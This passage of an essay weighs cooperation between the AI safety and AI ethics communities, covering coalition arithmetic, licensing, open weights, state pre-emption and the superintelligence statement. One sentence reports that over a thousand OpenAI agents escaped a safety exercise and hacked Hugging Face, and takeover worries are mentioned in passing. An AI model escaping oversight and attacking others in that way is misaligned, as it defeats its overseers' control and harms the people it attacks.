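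If safety researchers had routinely applied the older check from the start, they would have known sooner not to rely on those scores. One team did compare trained and random models in 2023, but it used very small models, and for those the scores differed between the two. The check comes from research on explaining AI decisions, which both fields draw on, rather than from AI ethics itself. The example therefore shows what safety researchers lose by neglecting a neighbouring literature, but ethics researchers produced only part of that literature.

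### The case for staying apart

Some researchers think a degree of separation is healthy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more joint work on shared problems, but they acknowledge that independent communities can pursue different lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. Using the same methods can also spread the same mistakes. If ethics researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders for their audits because of the early scores, the same faulty measure would have misled both fields. Agreement between the fields is also more convincing when they reach it separately, as they did on whether a model's reasoning reveals its bias.

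A division of labour also saves time. Studying how warehouse workers experience automated management takes months of interviews and the workers' trust, while studying how AI agents might collude takes computing power and a knowledge of game theory. Few people can do both well, and a joint paper might be worse than two separate ones.

Such specialisation would be expected to produce high homophily, because people in specialised fields write mostly with their own colleagues. Roytburg and Miller compare their network with random ones, which doesn't show whether 83% is unusually high for two specialised fields. Judging that would require the same figure for another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing.

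Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, go further and argue that the fields' aims can conflict. For example, someone worried about misinformation will welcome research on stopping language models from making things up, because the harm comes from the model's incompetence. But someone worried about an AI takeover fears a competent model with the wrong goals, and may object to making it more capable without other precautions. Jha and colleagues therefore propose separate conferences and reviewers for different ideas of what alignment means.

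Jha and colleagues are right that a reviewer who rejects a paper's purpose is badly placed to judge how well the paper achieves it. But the conflict they describe is also a reason for the two groups to keep reading each other. If a remedy for misinformation did make an AI takeover more likely, the people working on misinformation would need to know. Jha and colleagues seem to accept this, since they also want researchers to state which idea of alignment they are using and to explain the differences to policymakers.

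Researchers can read the other field's work and still keep most of the benefits of separation. The hiring experiment needed only two people who knew both literatures, not a joint conference or a co-author from the ethics community. Co-authorship may therefore be the wrong measure, and the large share of papers in both fields that never mention the other is more worrying than the 83% figure for co-authorship.

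Reading each other's work is not enough when the two fields' remedies interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased language models against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A company has to put all its safeguards into the same model, so a team that tested only for resistance to attack could make the model less fair without finding out. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark that would require a model both to resist users' attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

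## Arguments for and against an alliance

A handful of researchers could build a shared benchmark without asking anyone else. Changing the law takes votes and public support, which neither community can easily raise alone, so several people have proposed that the two campaign together. The case for an alliance has four premises:

1. The same companies cause both kinds of harm.
2. Many remedies would reduce both.
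3. Governments and companies would find joint pressure harder to resist.
4. Working together would cost each side little.

If all four hold, the communities' disputes with each other are taking up energy they need to deal with the companies. But an alliance could mean anything from signing one letter to sharing a budget, and a reason to sign a letter together may not justify sharing a budget.

### Proposals for working together

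Baum proposed in 2018 to replace the dispute over present and future AI with one between "societalists", who think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want to develop it for its own sake. Someone worried about biased sentencing and someone worried about extinction are both societalists, so he wanted them to work together to persuade everyone else.

The two communities could start by making it normal for AI researchers to care how their work affects society. They could also support technical research that applies to both current and future AI, such as the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which people on both sides praised. And they could bring people who understand AI into government, where their expertise would still be useful when more advanced systems arrived.

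Baum advised allies to put present harms first in most cases, because more researchers and officials care about them. He expected this to help with long-term risks too, since good habits last and AI that is now far off will eventually be near-term. He also hoped that some people who began with present harms would reflect on ethics and come to care about future generations, which an ethics researcher could fairly read as a plan to recruit her.

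His dividing line is less useful now. The leaders of AI companies say they are building AI for the good of humanity, which makes them societalists by their own account, but they are the people both communities most want to restrain.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a more limited form of cooperation. They worried that people who believe in a divide will behave as though it exists, and so create one. Their remedy was an incompletely theorised agreement, a term the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined in the 1990s for agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. For example, an ethics researcher may want outsiders to audit AI models because companies hide discrimination, while a safety researcher may want the same audits because companies may hide dangerous abilities.

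Stix and Maas drew on three historical cases. The discouraging one is nanotechnology, where researchers who imagined machines that could build almost anything atom by atom fell out with a majority who wanted attention and funding for more modest work. The encouraging ones are the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against each other's missiles. Some of the American experts who had promoted arms control hoped for disarmament, while others only wanted a more stable nuclear standoff.

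Neither success is a close match for AI. Most of the people at Asilomar belonged to one profession and were setting rules for their own laboratories. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so a similar bargain on AI might leave out the issues ethics researchers care about. The treaty lasted thirty years, which shows that an agreement can last even when the parties have different reasons for it. But each government could threaten to retaliate if the other cheated, and neither AI community has comparable leverage over the other.

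Stix and Maas concede that these agreements can be brittle, may only be stopgaps, and can hide disagreement behind vague wording. Almost anyone would support "human oversight of AI", for example, but an ethics researcher may mean that someone refused a loan can appeal to a person, while a safety researcher may mean that someone can switch the system off. This disagreement would emerge when they tried to write the law.

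In *We are fighting a shared battle*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after GPT-4 came out, Gideon Futerman argued that a few AI companies have the power to make decisions for everyone else, and that this power is the source of both kinds of harm. He called for a broad coalition to take on the companies through protests, newspapers, political parties and the courts, with tools such as competition law, copyright suits and limits on computing power. He did not want the communities to merge or give up their existing research.

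Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious. They argue for critical bridging between research problems only, although it can also apply to communities or worldviews. This could mean organised debates, joint attempts to make a model misbehave, or tests that both sides design. An incompletely theorised agreement lets people leave their reasons unspoken, whereas critical bridging requires them to say where they disagree. That is slower, but it would have exposed the confusion over "human oversight" before anyone signed.

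### Whether the companies are a common opponent

Futerman's account fits the largest AI companies fairly well. Both communities have reason to object to a company that takes artists' work without permission, then rushes to release its next model before anyone understands the last one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that papers engaging with both fields broadly agree that competition between developers undermines precautions.

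But many present harms have little to do with those companies. Stopping OpenAI from training its next model wouldn't keep police from arresting the wrong man because of an old facial recognition program, or a warehouse from using simple software to decide whom to fire.

The communities also disagree about what the companies are making. Gebru told Democracy Now! that claims of existential risk are overblown, and she regards them as marketing. In her view, signing a joint statement that called AI dangerously powerful would help advertise it. Safety researchers who signed a statement that AI doesn't work would be telling politicians not to worry about the next model.

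Futerman argued that it hardly matters whether AI is a "stochastic parrot" or close to superintelligence, because the same companies are responsible either way. One reader of his essay objected that if AI will never be very powerful, it does less harm, and its benefits may well outweigh that harm. The reader compared this to wind farms, which hurt wildlife but shouldn't be opposed for that reason alone. Futerman answered that even a stupid system could cause a catastrophe if a government connected it to nuclear weapons. The reader replied that this is a reason to keep AI away from nuclear weapons, which is a much narrower goal than restraining AI research.

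The reader's argument is stronger, because what AI can do affects which remedy makes sense. Events since 2023 have also supported the safety researchers' view of where capabilities were heading. But a model that can solve a famous mathematics problem may still be unreliable at screening job applicants, so people can accept that AI is powerful and still call it faulty.

The two sides could also demand evidence from companies without first agreeing on what it will show. Of the 163 papers that engage with both fields, about three-quarters of those from each side discuss what it takes to support a claim that a system is safe. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers complain that a probe meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may only detect the word "not". Both sides would benefit from a law that made companies prove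 to outsiders their claims about how capable and how safe their systems are.

### Open models, licences and lawsuits

Independent audits and public accident reports are the easiest remedies for the two communities to share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 13 of the 38 safety papers that try to bridge the fields discuss this kind of public oversight. Only one of the 21 ethics papers that try to do so discusses it, but seven of the 26 ethics papers that confront AI safety do. The counts are small and nobody checked how the papers were classified, but they suggest that some critics of AI safety are interested in the same remedy as the safety researchers who want to cooperate.

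The communities' aims conflict more over who should be allowed to have a powerful model. A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an answer, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, publishing the weights helps research and innovation, but they cannot be taken back afterwards. Someone who fears that a future model could help build a biological weapon will therefore want to keep some weights secret.

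Many people concerned with present harms see secrecy as the problem. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes the argument that open models could act as a check on large technology firms and spread the economic benefits of AI. Open models also let researchers work without a company's permission. The experiment that removed racial bias from hiring models required access to the models' internals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the main disagreement here is over how much central control of AI is justified.

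Opposing the AI companies doesn't settle whether model weights should be released openly, because the companies disagree about it. When Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, it argued that openness was safer because outside developers could find and fix problems, TIME reported. Some arguments for openness also come from people who take the danger seriously. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

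*The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests, as a compromise, making commercial distributors, cloud providers and companies that adapt open models liable for foreseeable harm when safeguards are defective or missing. This would please people who want somebody to be responsible, but it would not stop a person from downloading the weights and running them at home, and a court can't compensate the victims of a pandemic that kills millions. The obvious fallback is to ban only the most dangerous open models, but *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* mentions a poll in which AI experts were split even on banning those that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction.

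The argument over licences is similar. Under a licensing law, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model, while under liability law it pays for any damage afterwards. People who expect a catastrophe tend to prefer licensing, because a catastrophe might leave no one alive to bring a lawsuit. Critics who fear regulatory capture, as Gebru does, prefer liability under existing laws.

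Safety researchers also disagree about licensing. TIME's source at Anthropic said the company kept its name off a joint paper by AI laboratories because the paper emphasised licensing over measures such as liability. Clark had earlier called licensing "bad policy".

The conflict between licensing and liability is easier to resolve than the one over open weights, because a law can require both. Drivers, for example, need a licence and still have to pay for the damage they cause. Licensing would weaken liability only if a company could use its licence as a defence in court, or if the licensing law overrode other laws. Ethics researchers could offer to support licensing if the bill rules out both.

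### Whether joint pressure is stronger

A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion imagined a council where 30% of members worry about present harms and another 30% about extinction. Neither group can pass a bill alone, but together they have a majority and can pass one that addresses both concerns.

The arithmetic assumes that nobody leaves when the groups combine. In a council of 100, if ten of the members worried about extinction refuse to vote for rules on bias, the alliance has 50 votes and loses. In Washington, some would probably refuse for fear of being called "woke". The writer Jasmine Sun argues in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* that David Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen have effectively attached that label to AI safety.

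A joint campaign can also be less persuasive than two separate ones. A senator who hears the same request from a civil rights group and a group worried about rogue AI, and knows the two dislike each other, has some reason to think the request is sensible. If the groups arrive together with the same talking points, they may look like a single lobby.

Futerman cited solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as a technology that small coalitions had held back for at least a decade. Another reader replied that governments had never considered such technologies a core national interest, whereas the United States and China both see AI as one. This difference is a good reason to expect less from a coalition, but it applies equally to safety groups that campaign alone.

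### How much compromise is worth making

The value of an alliance depends heavily on its terms, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a safety group has drafted a bill that makes companies submit their most powerful models to outside testing. If the group campaigns alone, the bill has a 20% chance of passing. An ethics group offers its support in exchange for rules on discrimination. To make room for those rules, the drafters weaken the testing requirements. The new bill keeps 60% of the original's safety value and has a 35% chance of passing.

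If the original bill is worth 1 to the safety group, the expected values are:

- alone: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20
- in coalition: 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21

The coalition is barely better. If it raised the chance to 0.33 instead of 0.35, its expected value would be 0.198 and the group should campaign alone. The group should also campaign alone if meetings, lost supporters and other drawbacks of working together lower the coalition's expected value by more than 0.01.

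In general, let *p* be the chance of passing the bill alone, *q* the chance in coalition, and *k* the share of the safety value that survives. The coalition is better when *qk* > *p*, or

*k* > *p*/*q*

Here *p*/*q* is 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57, so the alliance is worthwhile only if the safety group gives up less than about 43% of what it wanted. If an ally doubled the chance of success, the alliance would be worthwhile as long as the group kept more than half of what it wanted.

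This calculation assigns no value to the rules on discrimination. If the safety group values them at 0.10, the joint bill is worth 0.70 to it and the expected value rises to 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245. People who dismiss present harms therefore have less to gain from an alliance than people who care about those harms, and potential allies have reason to trust them less.

The condition has to hold for both groups. Suppose the ethics group's rules on discrimination would have a 0.30 chance of passing as a separate bill, and the joint bill keeps 80% of their value. The coalition is then worth 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28 to the ethics group, less than the 0.30 it expects alone, so it should refuse even though the safety group would gain.

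Timing can reverse the answer as well. Suppose that a failed campaign can try again next year, with a chance *r* of passing the full safety bill, but that a weak law would settle the matter for the time being. Ignoring any value in the discrimination rules, campaigning alone is now worth 0.20 + 0.80*r*, and the coalition 0.21 + 0.65*r*. The difference is 0.15*r* − 0.01, so campaigning alone is better if *r* is above about 0.07. The general condition for joining becomes

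*q*(*k* − *r*) > *p*(1 − *r*)

A safety researcher who expects dangerous systems within months should be readier to compromise now, because a law passed next year may come too late. Someone who expects them in twenty years has time to wait for a better bill. A weak law might also lead to a stronger one, particularly if it creates an agency with trained staff, and that would weaken the case for waiting.

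### Diluted priorities and bad faith

Another of Futerman's readers worried about a problem less visible than a weakened bill, that coalition members would stop saying what they think because their "allies in AI ethics will think it's weird". Someone else replied that allies also know things the safety community doesn't. Both effects are likely, and which is larger probably depends on how close the alliance is. A group can join its allies in supporting one bill and still publish whatever it likes, which it couldn't do if they shared a press office.

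Funding raises a similar problem. An effective altruist who funds research on bias is supposed to believe that it does more good than funding mosquito nets or another safety project. Some will believe this, but others might fund it to win the sympathy of ethics researchers, who could reasonably resent being bought.

A participant in another discussion on the Forum said some safety advocates had also proposed rules for everyday AI systems purely to slow the technology down, and warned of a backlash. Futerman came close to recommending the same approach. When asked which tests of AI models a coalition should support, he said both communities' tests were important, but added that the more hurdles companies had to clear, the better, because this would slow them down.

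He said so openly, and an incompletely theorised agreement lets people support the same rule with different motives. Hiding the motive is bad faith, but even an open motive can make the rule worse. Suppose one audit for racial bias takes six months and finds little, while another takes a day and finds a lot. People whom a biased system has turned away want the quick audit, but someone who only wants delay will prefer the slow one. An ethics researcher who doubts an ally's motives could propose the quick audit and see whether the ally supports it.

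### Why some ethics researchers refuse

Most of these proposals come from people closer to AI safety. Baum works at an institute that studies global catastrophes, and Futerman was writing for effective altruists. Some of the best-known ethics researchers don't want to reconcile with the safety community.

Bender (2023), in *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, rejected the idea that there is a rift to repair, because a schism divides a group that was once united and she denied that the two communities ever were. The opening of her post, which OODA Loop reprinted, contrasts people working on actual harms with people whose fears come from "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs' going rogue". If the fears are fantasies, compromising with the people who hold them means treating those fears as partly true.

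Gebru believes that AI safety makes present harms worse. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she wrote that effective altruism was driving the research agenda in AI and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems". Her charge has some basis, given Open Philanthropy's reported grant to OpenAI. If she is right, asking her to join safety researchers against the AI companies amounts to asking her to join some of those companies' founders and backers. Safety researchers who have never worked for an AI company or taken money from its founders can say that this doesn't describe them, but she would still have to find out who they are.

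An ethics group also risks more in an alliance than a rich safety organisation does. If the safety organisation pays for the staff and commissions the polls, it will probably choose the message too. And it could display the ethics group's name without changing its own work.

AlgorithmWatch's position leaves more room for an alliance, because Loi and colleagues object to the focus on superintelligence, not to all concern about long-term risks. A safety group could easily meet that objection in a bill on audits or liability by leaving superintelligence out, but it could hardly do so in a treaty banning superintelligence.

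### Whether support for Gebru in 2020 would have prevented the hostility

Some effective altruists think their movement missed its chance for an alliance when Gebru left Google. One wrote on the Forum that people worried about extinction had given her almost no support, that no prominent effective altruist seemed to have signed the letter defending her, and that this had probably contributed to her later opposition. Another called support a "super low-cost way to show solidarity" and suggested that if effective altruists had offered it, Gebru and Torres might never have become allies.

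By December 2020, the quarrel was already years old. Crawford had called talk of extinction a distraction four and a half years earlier, and in 2018 Baum described a "sometimes bitter debate". Signatures on a letter that December could at most have kept the existing hostility from getting worse.

Gebru doesn't mention the missing support in her own explanations either. In her 2022 article, she objected to effective altruism's influence on AI research. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled approaching Torres about writing together and said she was primarily interested in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". Support from effective altruists would not have changed the history she wanted to write about. She might even have seen it as an attempt to gain influence over her.

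People don't always state their personal grievances, however, and others have stated this one. Years after Google forced Gebru out, Mitchell and Whittaker both criticised Hinton for not speaking up at the time. If a few well-known safety researchers had spoken up, their successors could have answered that complaint. They might also have known some ethics researchers well enough to call them before the pause letter cited their work.

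Safety researchers' silence about Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 plausibly made relations between the two communities worse. It is implausible that supporting her would have prevented the hostility, because the two sides would still have disagreed about what language models can do and who should control them. Safety researchers had a better reason to defend her, since they also need companies to let their own researchers publish unfavorable findings.

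### Four courses for safety researchers

Safety researchers can choose among at least four ways of dealing with AI ethics.

| Course | What it involves | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy alone | Not belittling present harms, and objecting when colleagues do | Needs no partner and costs almost nothing | Changes no laws |
| Issue-by-issue cooperation | Backing particular bills or studies with whoever agrees | Each side can turn down a bad bargain | Allies have to build trust again each time |
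| Lasting coalition | Sharing a programme, and perhaps staff and money | Allies can trade concessions over several years | Ties each side to the other's priorities and reputation |
| Separation | Campaigning and researching alone | Keeps the message simple | Allies never learn where their remedies clash |

Safety researchers can be courteous to people who study bias whatever relationship the two communities choose, even if they decline every joint project. But courtesy alone might not satisfy critics for long. Ethics researchers have heard companies speak politely about fairness for years, and will want to see what safety researchers do when a bill on discrimination needs support.

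Working separately makes most sense when an alliance would alienate the people a group relies on. A safety group that talks mainly to Republican legislators may do better alone, and so may an ethics group whose members distrust anyone connected with Anthropic. Such groups can still read each other's research. But if they campaign for conflicting laws without talking to each other, a legislator who wants to pass neither can cite each group against the other.

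Partners in a lasting coalition can credibly promise to make up each other's losses later, which people who work together only once can't do. In the invented example, the ethics group refused because it expected 0.28 from the joint bill and 0.30 alone. A partner it trusted could have promised to make up the difference on the next bill. But that trust is missing, and someone who thinks her partner's ideology descends from eugenics won't accept a promise about next year.

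Issue-by-issue cooperation requires less of everyone. Each group can estimate what a particular bill is worth to it, and leave if the terms get worse. Safety researchers can also oppose their allies on open weights while supporting them on liability. They would have to tolerate attacks from the same people the following week without responding in kind. They could sensibly begin by working with a group like AlgorithmWatch on a bill on independent audits, since neither side would first have to convince the other about superintelligence.

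## Alliances that have been tried

Safety advocates have already signed declarations alongside trade unions, evangelical leaders and Steve Bannon, and have founded an association meant to advocate for both safe and ethical AI. These attempts are a better guide to what an alliance can achieve than invented numbers, although outsiders can rarely tell what would have happened without one.

### Defending state laws

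Congress has passed few laws on AI, so the states have written most of the American rules. Many of these deal with present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. Others aim to prevent catastrophe, including SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025 to make the developers of the most powerful models more open about safety. Since 2025, members of Congress have repeatedly proposed overriding, or pre-empting, state AI laws, which threatened laws that each community wanted.

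| When | Proposal | Who opposed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ban enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years, through a budget bill | More than 140 organisations | The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill | More than 250 organisations and 36 state attorneys general | The attempt failed |
| June 2026 | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 130 organisations and 200 state lawmakers | Companies were still asking for pre-emption that autumn |

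Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, convened all three groups of organisations. Its *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* names the Alphabet Workers Union among the 2025 signatories, and its *250+ Orgs to Congress* lists Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Children's Advocacy Institute. The attorneys general, who came from both parties, wrote separately. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports that they were worried about scams, chatbots that feed delusions, and AI tools that engage children in "highly inappropriate ways".

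The organisations that Demand Progress publicised were mostly concerned with present harms. People worried about dangerous AI made their own case against pre-emption. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups said it wanted Congress to protect AI company employees who report safety problems, and pointed out that this protection would do little if there were no laws for companies to break. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on both catastrophic and everyday risks, publicised the state lawmakers' letter. These separate groups cooperated loosely by pressing for the same vote, and nobody had to sign anything about superintelligence or give up a demand to take part.

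The 2026 bill was a harder test because it offered safety advocates something in return. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored it. Supporters presented it mainly as a way to turn state laws like SB 53, which require transparency about the most powerful models, into federal law. A safety group that cared only about catastrophe could have accepted that bargain and given up the other state laws.

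The opponents wrote their letter, published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, to prevent such a split. The signatories agreed that the bill contained important proposals, but wanted Congress to consider them without pre-emption. The bill would have overridden state laws on the "development" of AI, and the signatories expected companies to argue that this covered almost any AI law, from civil rights to child safety. A state attorney general with a small budget might then drop a case without having lost in court. The state lawmakers listed laws they thought were at risk, including those against training models on child abuse material or building AI that discriminates against workers.

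A rival coalition argued in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) that companies need one predictable standard while Congress works out a lasting framework, and it asked only for a temporary override of certain state laws. Fifty sets of rules could burden a small developer, but a temporary override leaves nothing in place of the state laws if Congress never finishes the framework.

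The campaign held together for more than a year, longer than most alliances in this field. Its effect is harder to judge. The 99 to 1 Senate majority must have included many senators whom no letter from a union or a safety group would have moved, and state officials have their own reasons to resist a loss of power. The opponents were also defending existing laws, so they only had to stop Congress from acting, which is usually much easier than getting it to act.

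### The statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by another group.

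The call for a prohibition drew an unusually varied group of signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The organisers had evidently learned from the complaints about the pause letter. In a paragraph of context above the demand, they listed economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity before extinction, but they described these as possible harms rather than present ones.

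Gebru, Bender and Mitchell weren't among the signatories the institute advertised, though they don't welcome the attempt to build superintelligence either. In a lecture described by the UC Davis School of Law, Gebru said the quest for artificial general intelligence exploits workers, centralises power and produces systems too broad in purpose to be made safe. She urged researchers to build small models for specific tasks instead. The institute also calls for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education, according to its press release. The two positions on what companies should build are close, but Gebru regards warnings about superintelligence as marketing for the companies.

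Some objections came from people who did expect powerful AI. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed, describes an argument with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball thought the statement was easy to sign only because it left out enforcement. He argued that somebody would build superintelligence anyway unless countries coordinated, and that coordinating would require a global body powerful enough to stop everyone, which he considered worse. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is far easier to carry out.

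Ball is right about enforcement, since an inspector can recognise a child in a factory but may not know which training run will produce superintelligence. Tegmark is right that people can reject a goal before they know how to prevent it. Their exchange shows that a broad statement can establish a shared worry among many people who may want very different laws. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, while some other signatories presumably thought it was a ban.

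Concessions can also fail to persuade the people they are meant for. Ball said that he would have kept quiet if the organisers had opposed superintelligence for ever, but that the condition about proving it safe worried him because he couldn't see how research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had imagined that the authors included this condition to win over people like Ball.

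The institute also overstated its public support. In the poll it released with the statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark restated the second figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% includes people with no opinion and people who want some other regulation. He would have been safer quoting the 64%, which was already a strong result.

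Politicians have since taken up the demand. In early September 2026, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, co-sponsored by Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That incident is at least as plausible a cause of the bill as the previous year's petition. Axios also repeats the objection that such warnings are a form of hype and that society should attend to AI's effects on a human scale, so the statement had not settled that dispute.

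Mowshowitz thinks a declaration can also do lasting damage. He declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but was at first glad that it existed. He later regretted having welcomed it, because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. A group can leave a narrow campaign when it is over, but opponents may quote a famous declaration against the group's whole field long afterwards.

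### Joining other people's campaigns

The Future of Life Institute changed its approach in January 2026, when it brought church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics and progressive organisers to a meeting in New Orleans. The Verge Today (2026) reports that the hosts hoped their guests would not fight. The meeting led to the institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. According to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the declaration's 34 principles fall under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, agency and liberty, and corporate accountability.

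The statement opens with a "race to replace" people as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs. It also criticizes an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity itself. Torres makes a similar accusation against parts of the safety movement. By including this criticism, the institute distanced itself from a view that both Christian conservatives and left-wing critics detest. Racial and sexual bias, which matter most to many ethics researchers, aren't among the five headings, though some are broad enough to include them. That omission probably made it easier for conservatives to sign.

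Two months later, the Future of Life Institute supported a letter to Congress that other groups had drafted. Forty organisations, led by the Economic Policy Institute, the technology arm of the AFL-CIO union federation and two other groups, asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI laws. They warned that employers' use of AI could expose workers to discrimination and weaken their rights. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names on 7 May, after the others had sent the letter.

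The institute signed late, which required little of it, and it hadn't helped to write the demands. But its signature is the clearest case of a leading safety organisation publicly supporting a campaign against present harms, including discrimination, on the campaign's own terms. The institute can also cite it when an ethics researcher asks whether safety groups want to work together or only want to be listened to.

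Child safety has attracted allies more easily. The institute was already working with Florida on AI companion apps, and some conservatives were organising on their own. Fox News reports that the Alliance for a Better Future, whose policy council includes people from the Heritage Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, expected to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on behalf of worried parents and workers. A movement with that much money can choose its partners, and while it may welcome safety researchers' technical knowledge, it doesn't need their help to understand why parents are upset.

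Opponents of data centres are less natural allies. Some safety advocates like the idea of blocking data centres because AI companies need them to train larger models. Sanders and Bannon both oppose new ones, and Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) supports a bill by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to pause construction nationwide. But a family that objects to the noise and water use will be satisfied if the company builds somewhere else, which doesn't help someone who fears what the company will train there.

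Data centres also divide the unions that an alliance would need. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Fortune (2026) that his members work on more than 90% of American data centre projects, according to the union's own survey. National unions have negotiated agreements on several of the largest projects. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers increasingly on opposite sides. It proposes that the construction unions use their position to demand safety measures, job protection and a share of the profits from AI companies. That would give safety groups a way to work with these unions without asking them to oppose projects that employ their members.

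Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubts that groups worried about extinction, children, jobs and data centres can form an effective coalition, because they don't agree on what the threat is. Ethics organisations already have a coalition that doesn't depend on safety groups. Privacy advocates, unions and the AI Now Institute backed a "People's Action Plan" to counter the Trump administration's AI proposals. Safety groups that want their support will be joining a campaign with its own leaders and priorities.

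### What rival forecasters agreed on

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, holds that AI will probably transform the world within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The two groups have made the most careful attempt to set out their agreements and disagreements. Neither Kapoor nor Narayanan speaks for AI ethics, but many ethics researchers share their impatience with hype.

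The joint essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025. Members of both groups attended to identify strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised that they couldn't find any. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who attended, wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, and they rewrote it until all of them accepted every point.

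It helped that the two sides defined the disputed term, "strong AGI", as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, only faster and cheaper. Both then accepted that AI is a normal technology until it reaches that level, and that it wouldn't be normal if it got there within ten years. Each side had conditionally accepted the other's main point, but they still disagreed about whether AI would reach that level so soon. The three people on the *AI 2027* side gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan thought it would need long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress.

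The most useful of the eleven points of agreement for an alliance are about policy. All five forecasters wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They agreed that because nobody has solved alignment, today's AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. They also thought it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid advances in secret, though they disagreed about whether self-improving AI could produce such advances.

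Their shared forecasts have held up less well than their shared policies. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to discover new science independently. By October 2026, as Alexander told Pinker, a model inside OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Both groups made a serious error, since AI did in about a year what they thought it wouldn't do in three. But none of the policies depended on the forecast. Independent auditors are useful whether AI develops slowly or quickly, and faster progress makes them more urgent.

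The essay was easier to write than a pact between safety and ethics researchers would be, because all the participants were willing to settle their differences with evidence. They promised to keep working on measurements to show whose view of the future was right. None of the essay's eleven points is about discrimination, stolen artwork or who should own AI companies. No measurement will settle whether the worst-off people alive today should come before a larger number of people in the future.

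### From Bletchley to a joint association

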